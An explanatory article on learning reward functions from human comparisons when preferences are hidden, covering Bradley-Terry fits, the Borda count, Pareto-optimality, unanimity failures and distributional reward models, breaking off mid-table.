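# Learning Pareto-optimal sets of reward functions when user preferences are hidden

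## Comparisons, reward models and three meanings of Pareto-optimal

In preference learning, a machine learning system learns what people want from the choices they make between options. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard step in training chatbots. People look at two answers, or two short stretches of a robot's behaviour, and pick the one they prefer. Each recorded choice is called a comparison. The system learns a reward function from many comparisons, which gives better answers higher numbers. Further training then steers the system towards answers with high numbers.

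Developers usually pool the comparisons of many people and fit one reward function to the pool. Where people disagree, that function is a kind of average that may suit few of them. Several research groups have tried to recover a set of reward functions from the same pool, one for each body of opinion, even though nobody recorded who held which opinion. Much of this work borrows the idea of Pareto optimality from economics. An option is Pareto-optimal if no alternative is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Researchers apply the term to three different kinds of thing, and readers who confuse them can easily misread the results.

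### From comparisons to a policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) illustrates a comparison with an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's conversations with chatbots. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change. The person preferred the second answer. Developers collect such judgements because most people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

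A reward model is a reward function learned from such data. Engineers typically take a trained language model, remove its last layer and attach a new one that outputs a single number. To fit it they need an assumption about how rewards turn into choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. If r(a) and r(b) are the rewards of two answers, the chance that a person prefers a is

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r(a) − r(b))))

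Only a's lead in reward matters. The confidence parameter β sets how reliably people pick the option with the higher reward. At β = 0 every choice is a coin toss. With β = 1 a lead of 1 wins 73% of the time, with β = 5 it wins more than 99% of the time, and as β grows without limit the person never errs. (Notation varies: Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write η for this quantity and keep β for another.)

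Adding the same constant to every reward changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons can be used to estimate differences between rewards but not their zero point. Doubling every reward while halving β also leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the usual formula omits β.

Fitting a reward model means adjusting it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty of log(1 + exp(−lead)), where the lead is the reward of the preferred answer minus the reward of the other. The penalty is 0.13 if the preferred answer leads by 2 and 2.13 if it trails by 2. A reward function passes a comparison if it ranks the two answers as the person did, whatever the size of the lead.

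The last step trains the policy, the rule by which the system chooses its answers. Training maximises the average reward minus τ times a penalty for drifting away from the original policy. Without the penalty, training would favour answers that the imperfect reward model scores too highly. In the ideal case, the trained policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/τ), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales. This can magnify small differences in reward, as Halpern and colleagues warn. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.2, the one with the higher reward ends up with 55% of their combined probability at τ = 1 and 88% at τ = 0.1.

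Some methods skip the reward model and fit the policy to the comparisons directly. A policy passes a comparison if it gives the preferred stretch of behaviour a higher probability than the other stretch.

### Hidden context

The Bradley-Terry model puts one reward function behind everybody's choices. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, replace it with a utility u(a, z). Here a is the option and z is anything else that affects the choice, such as who is answering or what instructions they had. The learning system receives a and never z, which is why they call z hidden context. If z follows some distribution D across the pool, the share of comparisons that a wins against b is

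p(a, b) = the probability, with z drawn from D, that u(a, z) > u(b, z)

with ties counting as half a win.

*Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that hands things to people, who may prefer one side or the other depending on their dominant hand. Suppose nine people in ten want the right side. The right side then wins 90% of the pooled comparisons, and a Bradley-Terry model fits them perfectly with a reward difference of log 9, about 2.2. The fit would be identical if everyone wanted the right side but gave the wrong answer one time in ten. A robot that always uses the right side serves this second population well, but in the first it fails the same tenth of people every time.

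The most obvious source of hidden context is differences between people, but differences in labelling instructions are another. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, raters judged one half of the comparisons by which answer was more helpful and honest, and the other half by which was more harmless. Merging the halves hides which question each rater was answering. Siththaranjan and colleagues also count noise, irrationality, and facts available to people but not to the system, such as the date. They write noise as u(a, z) = μ(a) + z(a), a fixed utility plus a random error for each option. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a particular skewed bell curve, this is exactly the Bradley-Terry model, so using that standard model amounts to assuming that all hidden context is fresh noise of this kind.

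The interesting kind of hidden context stays with a person from one comparison to the next. A hidden group is a set of people who rank the options in the same order, though nobody recorded who belongs to it. Strength of preference doesn't matter, so two people who both prefer the right side are in the same group even if one prefers it strongly and the other only slightly.

### Anonymous and linked comparisons

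How much we can learn about the groups depends on whether the dataset records which comparisons came from the same person. Anonymous comparisons can't be traced to a person, so we can't tell whether any two came from the same one. Linked comparisons are two or more comparisons known to come from the same person, who may be unnamed.

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that helps show why it matters which comparisons came from the same person. Half of a population ranks three options A, B, C, in that order, and the other half ranks them C, B, A. When their comparisons are pooled, every pair splits evenly. The same happens in a second population where half rank the options B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. B is everyone's second choice in the first population and A is in the second, yet no number of anonymous comparisons can distinguish the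 two. One person who prefers A to B and also B to C would show that the population is the first one, assuming that nobody makes mistakes.

Disagreement does not always come from groups with different preferences. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) describe three populations that would each split evenly on a pair: one where everyone chooses at random, one where each half firmly prefers a different option, and one where nobody has a preference but everyone has to choose. Asking each person about the same pair twice separates the firm split from the other two. Telling random choice from forced choice requires letting people abstain.

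*Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of disagreement between pools of annotators, reports that few datasets have several people judge the same pair and keep their labels separate. MultiPref is one, with four judgements on each of 10,461 pairs. HelpSteer2 provides combined scores without annotator identities. PRISM assigns each conversation to one participant, so the comparisons within a conversation are linked, but no two people judge the same pair.

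### Domination and the Pareto set

One candidate dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto set consists of the candidates that no other candidate dominates. These are the standard definitions, and La Cava, Helmuth and colleagues (2017), in *A probabilistic and multi-objective analysis of lexicase selection and epsilon-lexicase selection*, apply them with every single test case as an objective of its own. The same can be done with comparisons. Suppose the robot's designers have four comparisons and three candidate reward functions:

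| Candidate | 1: upright cup over tilted cup | 2: gentle over abrupt | 3: right side over left | 4: left side over right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Q | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| S | pass | pass | fail | pass |

P gives both sides the same reward, so it fails comparisons 3 and 4. Q dominates P because Q passes 1, 2 and 3, while P passes only 1 and 2. S also dominates P. Neither Q nor S dominates the other, since each passes a comparison that the other fails. The Pareto set is therefore Q, the right-hander's reward, and S, the left-hander's.

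An averaged reward can belong to the Pareto set. With nine right-handers to one left-hander, a single reward function fitted to the pool would rank the options as Q does, and nothing dominates Q. The drawback is that fitting a single function gives only one member of the set.

Membership in the Pareto set also means less as the number of objectives grows. La Cava and colleagues note that with as many objectives as a typical problem has test cases, most candidates become non-dominated. Comparisons number in the thousands, and some are misclicks. A reward function that passes one misclicked comparison and little else stays in the Pareto set unless a better candidate also passes that comparison.

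The definition of Pareto-optimality in Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues' paper is stricter than the standard one. They call a policy Pareto-optimal relative to a set of others only if it passes some comparison that none of the others pass. If three policies pass comparisons 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 1 and 3 respectively, all three are Pareto-optimal under the standard definition but none are under theirs.

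### Three things that can be Pareto-optimal

In social choice theory, the study of voting and collective decisions, the objectives are people's utilities and the candidates are outcomes. Zhong and colleagues, who work in this tradition, give an example with three outcomes. A is worth 1 to the first half of the population and 0 to the second, C is worth 0 to the first half and 1 to the second, and B is worth ½ to each. All three are Pareto-optimal, whereas an option worth 0.4 to each half would not be, because B dominates it. The average utility is also the same for all three, at ½, so choosing B requires another rule, such as maximising the product of the utilities or the utility of the worst-off. To apply such a rule, Zhong and colleagues need to know which party each comparison came from.

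The same tradition has an axiom called Pareto optimality, or unanimity, which applies to a single reward function fitted to everyone. It requires that if every person prefers a to b, a must have the higher reward. A Bradley-Terry fit satisfies the axiom when each answer's reward can take any value. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge et al., 2024) showed that the fit can violate it when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, because the same weights must fit all comparisons, and the best overall fit may get a unanimous one wrong. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) extended this result to polynomials of any fixed degree and to small neural networks. Full unanimity is rare in a large pool, so the axiom is best seen as a minimum standard.

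In Pareto Optimal Preference Learning, the method of Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, "Pareto-optimal" has the same meaning as in the robot table. The candidates are reward functions or policies, and the objectives are individual comparisons. The method searches for Pareto-optimal candidates with lexicase selection, which filters a pool of candidates through the comparisons one at a time in random order.

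This second sense differs from the first in the example of A, B and C. The pool there contains six kinds of comparison, two contradictory ones for each pair of options. Any strict ranking passes exactly one of the two for each pair, so no strict ranking dominates another. All six possible rankings are therefore Pareto-optimal, although users hold only two of them. A Bradley-Terry fit to the evenly split pool gives A, B and C equal rewards. This reward function passes no comparison, so all six rankings dominate it.

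The third sense comes from multi-objective reinforcement learning, where the reward is a vector with one component for each objective, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (Cherukuri and Lala, 2025) defines it through a policy's expected return on each component. A policy with returns (6, 6) dominates one with (5, 5), but neither (6, 6) nor (10, 2) dominates the other. People weigh the components differently, so someone with weights 0.8 and 0.2 prefers (10, 2), while someone with weights 0.3 and 0.7 prefers (6, 6). Despite the paper's title, its Pareto front consists of the returns of policies, not reward functions. Methods that offer a range of trade-offs between objectives known in advance also use "Pareto-optimal" in this sense. This sense is not fully separate from the first, because Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle,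 such as helpfulness, as a voter and then ask for unanimity among the principles.

### What a set of reward functions is for

When the pool contains hidden groups, the goal is a set that includes a good reward function for every group. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues state this goal in terms of policies. For each hidden group, the set should include a policy that is optimal under that group's reward function.

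One use of the set is to serve a particular user. The system asks the user for a few comparisons, finds the reward function in the set that matches most of them, and acts on it. This again requires linked comparisons, since the answers must come from the same person or at least the same group. But the system needs them only from that user, and the large training pool can stay anonymous.

The other use is to check that no group is sacrificed. A developer scores a proposed answer with every reward function in the set and looks at the low end of the scores, such as the tenth percentile, instead of the mean. An answer that most groups love but one hates then scores badly. Comparisons don't fix a zero point, so the developer first needs to put the scores on a common baseline. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues do this by subtracting each reward function's median score.

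The result of the check depends on which reward functions the set contains besides those of real groups. If the set contains only the two real groups' rankings of A, B and C, the check favours B, the only option that neither group ranks last. If it contains all six Pareto-optimal rankings, each option comes last in two of them, so the check rates all three equally. To serve a user, the set only has to contain the right reward function, but to protect groups it must also contain few reward functions that no real group has, and Pareto optimality across comparisons does not guarantee that.

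## One reward fitted to everyone's comparisons

Recovering a set of reward functions takes more work than fitting one function to everyone's pooled comparisons. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the single function measures, which is an average of something other than people's utilities.

### The Borda count

Suppose there are n options, and let p(a, b) again be the vote share of a against b. The Borda count of an option is its average vote share:

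BC(a) = (1/n) × [the sum of p(a, b) over all n options b]

The sum includes a itself, with p(a, a) = ½. The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, who wrote about elections in 1784. In Borda's voting rule, each ballot gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. If every voter ranks every option, counting points and averaging vote shares give the same ranking.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley-Terry fit also puts them in this order. They assume unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally likely to come up, and a reward function that can give each option any number at all. At the best fit, no small change to r(a) makes the data more probable. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the model must predict exactly as many wins for a as a really has:

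[the sum of σ(r(a) − r(b)) over all n options b] = n × BC(a)

Here σ(x) is the Bradley-Terry chance of winning with a lead of x, taking β = 1. Now replace r(a) on the left with a variable x. The sum becomes a function of x that is the same for every option and always rises with x. So a higher Borda count on the right requires a higher reward on the left. (An option that wins every comparison would need an infinite reward. The usual remedy is a small penalty on large rewards, which adds another rising term and leaves the argument intact.)

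They also checked this on synthetic data, with the numbers from 0 to 1 as the options. Options below 0.8 are worth their own value to everyone. An option a of 0.8 or more is worth 2a to half the people and nothing to the rest. Average utility therefore rises steadily from 0 to 1. But the Borda count drops from 0.9 to 0.45 at 0.8, because half the people would rather have almost any other option than one above that point. The fitted rewards closely followed the Borda count.

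In real datasets, some pairs are compared more often than others, so an option's reward also depends on which options it was compared with. The Borda count is best understood as the target of averaging when the data are balanced.

### A majority that cares little

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a company whose chatbot advises high-school students on college admissions. The company asks customers which answers they find helpful. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, but most customers come from richer families and would rather read about something else. Suppose these richer customers make up 80% of the total, and that the grant information lowers each one's utility by 1 unit and raises the utility of each of the other customers by 10 units.

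| | Show grant information | Leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| Utility to the 80% | −1 | 0 |
| Utility to the 20% | +10 | 0 |
| Average utility | +1.2 | 0 |
| Vote share | 20% | 80% |
| Borda count | 0.35 | 0.65 |

Showing the information gives higher average utility, but leaving it out gets the higher Borda count. A Bradley-Terry fit assigns the answer without the information a reward that is log 4, or about 1.39, higher than the reward for the answer with it. The vote shares, the Borda counts and the fit would all stay the same even if the grant were worth 1,000 units to each low-income student.

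Policy training can then make the problem worse. If the two answers start out equally likely, the ideal trained policy mentions the grant 20% of the time at τ = 1, but only about one time in a million at τ = 0.1.

Another of their results explains why the fitted reward loses information about how much each person has at stake. An option's Borda count is the share of all options that a person ranks below it, counting ties as half, averaged over the population. However badly a student needs the grant information, it can't rank higher than first on that student's list, whereas average utility has no such limit.

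It would be natural to conclude that averaging simply sides with the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it doesn't always do that either, with an example that has three options and three blocs of people:

| Option | Utility to 60% | Utility to 30% | Utility to 10% | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| Y | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
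| Z | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

X has the highest average utility, and 60% of people prefer it to each alternative. The fitted reward still ranks Y first, because Y beats Z by 90% to 10% and X beats Z only by 60% to 40%. If the developers had left Z out, X would have come first. So the order of two answers can depend on which other answers the raters saw.

The 60% could also make X win by lying. If slightly more than a sixth of them claimed to prefer Z to Y, Y's Borda count would fall below X's. Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count rewards this kind of misreporting, and Siththaranjan and colleagues note that reward models fitted to pooled comparisons have the same weakness.

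### What averaging has going for it

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted reward orders options by average utility if people's deviations from the population's mean utility for each option are independent across options and all follow the same distribution. The proof also requires that even a small lead in mean utility improve an option's odds of being preferred, which holds for normal and uniform deviations, among others. Of two options, the one with the higher mean is then more likely to be preferred to any third option, so its Borda count is higher.

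The college example is far from meeting this condition. Leaving the information out has zero deviation, while showing it has a deviation of −2.2 for most people and +8.8 for the rest. Hidden groups also tend to violate independence, because someone who likes one answer about grants will probably like the next. The order may still be correct in such cases, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. Averaging seems a sensible default when disagreement is mostly noise, but risky when it reflects lasting differences between people.

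The Borda count also depends only on vote shares, so it can be estimated from anonymous comparisons, even with one comparison per person. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that among voting rules that award points by rank, only the Borda count and rescaled versions of it have this property. Vote shares are not enough to count first choices, for instance. In the two earlier populations with identical vote shares, half the people in one rank A first, while nobody in the other does.

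Finally, averaging produces a single reward function that developers can use straight away. They don't have to ask each new user for comparisons to choose a function, or decide how to weigh one group against another, because the fitting procedure does the weighing. Muting strong preferences isn't always bad, either. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

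### Strength of preference leaves no trace

An algorithm can't always recover average utility from comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two populations and two options, a and b. Option a is worth 0 to everyone. In the first population, b is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, for an average of +1. In the second, b is worth 1 to half the people and −3 to the other half, for an average of −1. Both populations split evenly between a and b, so even unlimited comparisons can't distinguish them. A deterministic algorithm must therefore rank a and b the same way for both populations, and the ranking will be wrong for at least one.

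Linked comparisons wouldn't help here, because everyone in one population has a counterpart in the other who makes the same choices, however often we ask. We could tell the populations apart only if people sometimes chose the option they like less. If they make this mistake less often when more is at stake, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, their error rates carry some information about strength of preference.

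The theorem therefore limits sets of reward functions as much as it limits averages. The company could learn from a set that about a fifth of its users want the grant information. It would need another way to find out or decide how much they want it and whether that outweighs the annoyance to everyone else.

### Preferences that everyone shares

Even a developer who accepts all this would expect the averaged reward to respect unanimous preferences. With unrestricted rewards it does, and for balanced data the Borda count gives a short proof. Suppose everyone prefers a to b. Anyone who prefers b to a third option c then also prefers a to c, so p(a, c) is at least as large as p(b, c). Between a and b themselves, a wins every time. Adding up over all the options gives

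n × (BC(a) − BC(b)) ≥ p(a, b) − p(b, a) = 1

So a has the higher Borda count, by at least 1/n, and hence the higher reward.

Real reward models compute the reward from features of the answer, so they can score answers that nobody has compared. Unanimity can then fail, even when the reward is just a weighted sum of numerical features. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* calls this case linear social choice, and assumes that each voter also ranks the options by a weighted sum of the features, with their own weights.

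Weighted sums of features can't produce every ranking. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give the example of three options with a single feature, equal to 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks them in one direction and a negative weight in the other, so no weight produces the other four of the six possible rankings. They also show that d features are enough for any ranking of up to d + 1 options, barring coincidental alignments among the features, but a chatbot has far more possible answers than its reward model has features.

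The proof that unanimity can fail uses six options with two features each. A majority ranks three of them in the order a, b, c, and a minority ranks them in reverse. Each of these three has a near twin, marked with a prime. The table uses the values from a simulation of this construction in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026). These values avoid a small error in one of the published proof's vectors. The majority, 60% of voters, scores each option by the sum of its two features. The minority wants the first feature to be as low as possible and ignores the second.

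| Option | Features | Score for the 60% | Score for the 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 |
| a′ | (1.99, 1) | 2.99 | −1.99 |
| b | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 |
| b′ | (0.99, 1) | 1.99 | −0.99 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | (−0.01, 0.02) | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Every voter prefers c′ to c. A weighted sum ranks c′ above c only if its weight on the second feature is more than half its weight on the first. The best Bradley-Terry fit puts about 0.26 on the first feature and only about 0.02 on the second, so it ranks c above c′. It also fails to reproduce the majority's full ranking, although the majority's own weights would have produced it.

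Hollender and Kraiczy give the clearest account of why this happens. Because the two groups disagree about a, b and c, larger weights improve the fit for one group and worsen it for the other. This disagreement keeps the weights small, and comparisons between very different options influence them most. Including the twins, the dispute over a, b and c involves 12 comparisons, all between options at least 0.99 apart. In contrast, c and c′ are nearly identical and are compared only once. Ranking them wrongly adds a penalty of 0.694, against 0.693 for a tie, so correcting the error would barely improve the fit.

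If the weights have a fixed total length, the same budget effect can produce a wrong ranking even with only one voter. Suppose the voter's weights are (0.5, 1), and the options have features (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.01, 0.01). The voter scores them 0.5, 0 and 0.005. The best fit puts nearly all its weight on the first feature, because that increases the top option's lead over the other two. It then ranks those two in the wrong order.

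*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that the same problem arises for a broad class of convex penalties, not just Bradley-Terry. It also proves that every rule that instead uses only the majority's preference in each pair violates unanimity for some set of voters, if the rule's output must be a weighted sum.

Failures are harder to construct for more flexible reward models. Hollender and Kraiczy's counterexample for polynomials of degree d needs d(d + 1) + 2 options, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. They conjecture that the failure also occurs with deep networks and with transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

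It is less clear how much this matters in practice, because the misranked options in all these constructions are nearly identical, and a user might hardly notice which one ranked higher. Better evidence comes from real rankings, which Nasipuri and colleagues used to test a fix.

### Repairs

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proposes the oldest fix, which is to replace the fit with a voting rule. The rule uses each option's Copeland score, the number of other options it beats by majority. It fills the ranking from the top, giving each place to the highest-scoring option that some weighted sum could put there. It never places an option above one that everybody prefers to it, and it matches the majority on every pair whenever a weighted sum can. These guarantees assume that each voter's own ranking comes from a weighted sum, which nobody can check without asking people for complete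 rankings.

Rawat compared this Copeland-based rule with a Bradley-Terry fit on the six-option construction, using simulated voters who sometimes made mistakes. With 2,000 comparisons per pair, the fit violated unanimity in all 30 runs and the Copeland-based rule in none. The fit's failure rate rose towards 100% as comparisons accumulated. Both methods still put option a first, which the 40% rank last, so switching to the Copeland-based rule did not help them.

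One of two repairs from 2026, by Hollender and Kraiczy, keeps the standard fit and changes the data. It represents each comparison by the difference between the two answers' features, which has a direction and a length. If the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have the same length, and at least two voters have different priorities, the fitted weighted sum respects unanimity even for pairs of answers that nobody compared.

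The proof is by contradiction. With such even data, the penalty from each voter depends only on the size of the fitted weights and the angle between them and that voter's weights. Suppose the best-fitting weights got some unanimous preference wrong. Turning them towards that preference, without changing their size, could then reduce their angle to every voter's weights. This would lower every voter's penalty, so the original weights couldn't have been the best fit.

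Developers can easily make the lengths equal by rescaling the differences before fitting. In the six-option construction, this would magnify the difference between c and c′ about 45 times. Covering directions evenly is harder and may require reweighting the data or collecting more. Both conditions are necessary in general, since Hollender and Kraiczy found that unanimity can fail when directions are even but lengths are unequal. Agreement with the majority can fail even when both conditions hold. Hollender and Kraiczy ran no experiments, so it is unclear how close to even the data must be.

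Nasipuri and colleagues leave the data alone and loosen the reward function. They give each option c a private correction s(c), called slack, on top of its weighted sum:

reward of c = weighted sum of c's features + s(c)

A linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently, then finds the smallest total slack that gives the preferred option a minimum lead in every unanimous pair and every majority pair. In the example with features 0, 1 and 2, a weight of 1 and a slack of 1.001 for the middle option give it a reward of 2.001, above the other options' rewards of 0 and 2. If the majorities contradict one another, the method drops some majority pairs but never a unanimous one. A solution exists whatever the voters' preferences.

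The guarantee has a large gap, however, because slack exists only for options in the data. Developers have to score new answers with the weighted sum alone, which may still violate unanimity. A second version of the program narrows the gap by adding a penalty whenever the weighted sum by itself ranks a pair wrongly or with too small a lead.

Nasipuri and colleagues tested the weighted sums, without slack, on data from the Habermas Machine, a project in which people in groups of five each ranked four AI-written statements on a question. They used 500 questions, for a total of 2,000 statements, and described each statement by 768 features from a text-embedding model. The table shows the share of pairs that each method ranked wrongly.

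| Pairs | Bradley-Terry fit | Least slack | Slack with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 2.24% | 0.65% | 0.44% |
| Majority but not unanimous | 22.71% | 1.91% | 1.72% |
| All | 17.51% | 1.59% | 1.39% |

On real data, the standard fit overrules unanimous preferences only about one time in 45, where unanimous means that five people agreed. It overrules majority preferences much more often. The linear programs do far better, but the comparison favors them. Nasipuri and colleagues counted errors on the same pairs they had given the programs as constraints, and 768 weights leave a lot of room to fit 2,000 statements. Training a chatbot requires rewards that rank new statements well, and how well the repaired rewards would do this is an open question.

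Some disagreements can't be represented by any single reward function, however good its features. Suppose three groups of equal size rank A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. As *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) notes, a single score can't represent cyclic preferences. The Borda counts are all ½, so a Bradley-Terry fit gives the three options equal rewards and reproduces none of the majority preferences. Each group's ranking is consistent, though, so three reward functions, one per group, would represent the whole population exactly.

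## A distribution of scores for each answer

To fit one reward function per group, developers need a way to find the groups. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a smaller change, called distributional preference learning. Their reward model still scores one answer at a time and learns from anonymous comparisons, but it predicts a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. The spread of that distribution is meant to show how much the answer's utility varies with hidden context, such as who is rating it. The spread doesn't measure uncertainty from a shortage of data, so it may not disappear even with unlimited comparisons.

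### Two versions of the model

The mean-and-variance version gives each answer a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ(a) and standard deviation σ(a). To predict a comparison, it assumes that each answer draws a score from its own distribution and the higher score wins:

P(a over b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The loss for each recorded preference is −log of the probability the model gives that preference. If a's mean is 1 higher than b's, a wins 92% of the time when both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 64% of the time when both are 2.

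The categorical version uses ten evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1 and predicts a probability for each. If a person preferred a to b, the loss is

−log [the sum of p(i, a) × p(j, b) × w(i, j) over all pairs of scores i and j]

where p(i, a) is the probability that a has score i. The weight w is 1 if i is higher than j, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise. This version can put half the probability at each end of the scale, which a bell curve cannot do. To stabilise training, Siththaranjan and colleagues also added a small bonus for spreading the probability out.

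Anonymous comparisons carry some information about the spread of an option's scores, because a divisive option's vote share barely depends on its opponent. In the synthetic example with options from 0 to 1, option 0.9 is worth 1.8 to half the people and nothing to the rest. It splits the vote evenly against both 0.1 and 0.7, although everyone prefers 0.7 to 0.1. Giving each option a single score cannot fit all three results, but giving 0.9 a wide spread and the other two narrow spreads comes close. The models that Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted to this example predicted wide spreads for options above 0.8.

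### Measuring hidden context with r-squared

The predicted spreads also give a summary figure for a whole dataset. Let V be the variance of the mean scores across answers, and let S be the average variance within each answer's own spread. Then

r² = V / (V + S)

An r² near 1 means that the answers account for nearly all the variation in utility. The remaining share, 1 − r², is due to hidden context. In the synthetic example, the true utilities give V = 0.083 and S = 0.163, so r² is 0.34, even though people disagree about the value of only a fifth of the options.

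Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the measure on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons, where the hidden context is whether the rater was judging helpfulness or harmlessness. At first the prompt was enough to predict the criterion, because most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the human raters, its labels matched theirs 63% of the time.

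| Training data | r², mean-and-variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the mixing of the two criteria. But an r² of 0.53 indicates mixed data in one version and harmlessness data alone in the other, so no single threshold identifies mixed data in both. r² works best for comparing datasets under the same version, but a developer who has only the pooled data has no r² from unmixed data to compare with.

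### Judging answers by a low quantile

Siththaranjan and colleagues used the same experiment to test whether the spreads could make a reward model safer. They collected 187 pairs of replies that ChatGPT and Claude wrote in 2023 to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. Each pair had one safe and one harmful reply, and the researchers counted how often each reward model scored the harmful one higher. Helpfulness accuracy is how often the model agreed with human raters about which of two ordinary replies was more helpful. All the reward models were versions of Llama-2-7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, so the rates may not carry over to current models.

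| Reward model | Training data | Harmful reply scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score (averaged reward) | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, by mean | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, by low quantile | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, by mean | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
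| Categorical, by low quantile | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The averaged reward scored the harmful reply higher in 47 of the 187 pairs. The categorical version, judged by its low quantile, did so in 25, but its helpfulness accuracy was two percentage points lower. The spreads did not help without this cautious rule, since both distributional models did worse than the averaged reward when judged by their means. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues report that Pareto Optimal Preference Learning later reached 15.0% with a similar low-quantile rule.

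The low quantile here is the score that an answer falls below only 1% of the time. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is μ − 2.33σ. Suppose a harmful reply has mean 1 and standard deviation 1.5, and a refusal has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The harmful reply has the higher mean, but its low quantile is −2.5, compared with −1.2 for the refusal.

This rule doesn't treat harm as worse than unhelpfulness. A refusal also does well on one criterion and badly on the other, because it is harmless but useless. With normal distributions, the rule can rank a harmful reply below one with a lower mean only if the harmful reply also has the wider spread.

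### Losing track of who holds which view

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues object that separate score distributions for each answer leave out persistent annotator identity, their term for the way a person's preferences carry over from one comparison to the next. The following example, adapted from theirs, has two groups of equal size and three states that a robot might pass through.

| | State A | State B | State C | Path A, B | Path A, C |
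|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to group 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Worth to group 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Every state is worth 1 to half the people and 0 to the other half, so all three states have the same distribution of values. The path through A and B gives each group a total of 1, while the path through A and C gives group 1 a total of 2 and group 2 a total of 0. We can't tell the fair path from the unfair one using the separate distributions. If we add them as if they were independent, we get a total of 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼ for either path, which is wrong for both. Two reward functions, one for each row of the table, give the correct totals.

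Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues acknowledge that this loss need not matter for single answers, as opposed to sequences, because the risk of an answer depends only on the spread of its own scores. Chatbots are usually trained on single answers, with a reward model scoring one complete reply at a time.

A distribution of scores for each answer can show whether the answer is divisive, but it isn't enough to serve a particular user. Someone who likes A will also like C, and three identical distributions don't show that.

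The missing link can also distort the spreads learned for single answers, because the same person judges both answers in a comparison. Suppose the college chatbot has two answers about the Pell Grant, and the first is slightly better written. The low-income 20% value them at 10 and 9, and everyone else values them at −1 and −2. Everyone prefers the first, but the model draws the two scores independently. With the true spreads, it would predict that the second answer wins 16% of the time, when the first score comes from a richer user and the second from a low-income one. To fit the unanimous votes, the model has to learn spreads that differ from the true ones.

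### Tests on real disagreement

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested the mean-and-variance version on ordinary disagreement between raters, using the separate judgements behind the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets. Raters diverged on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, mostly over things like length, format or an unclear request. All the models in the table below started from Llama-3-8B, a Meta model from 2024. Detection is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen divisive pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair on which raters agreed, so random guessing scores 0.5.

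| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
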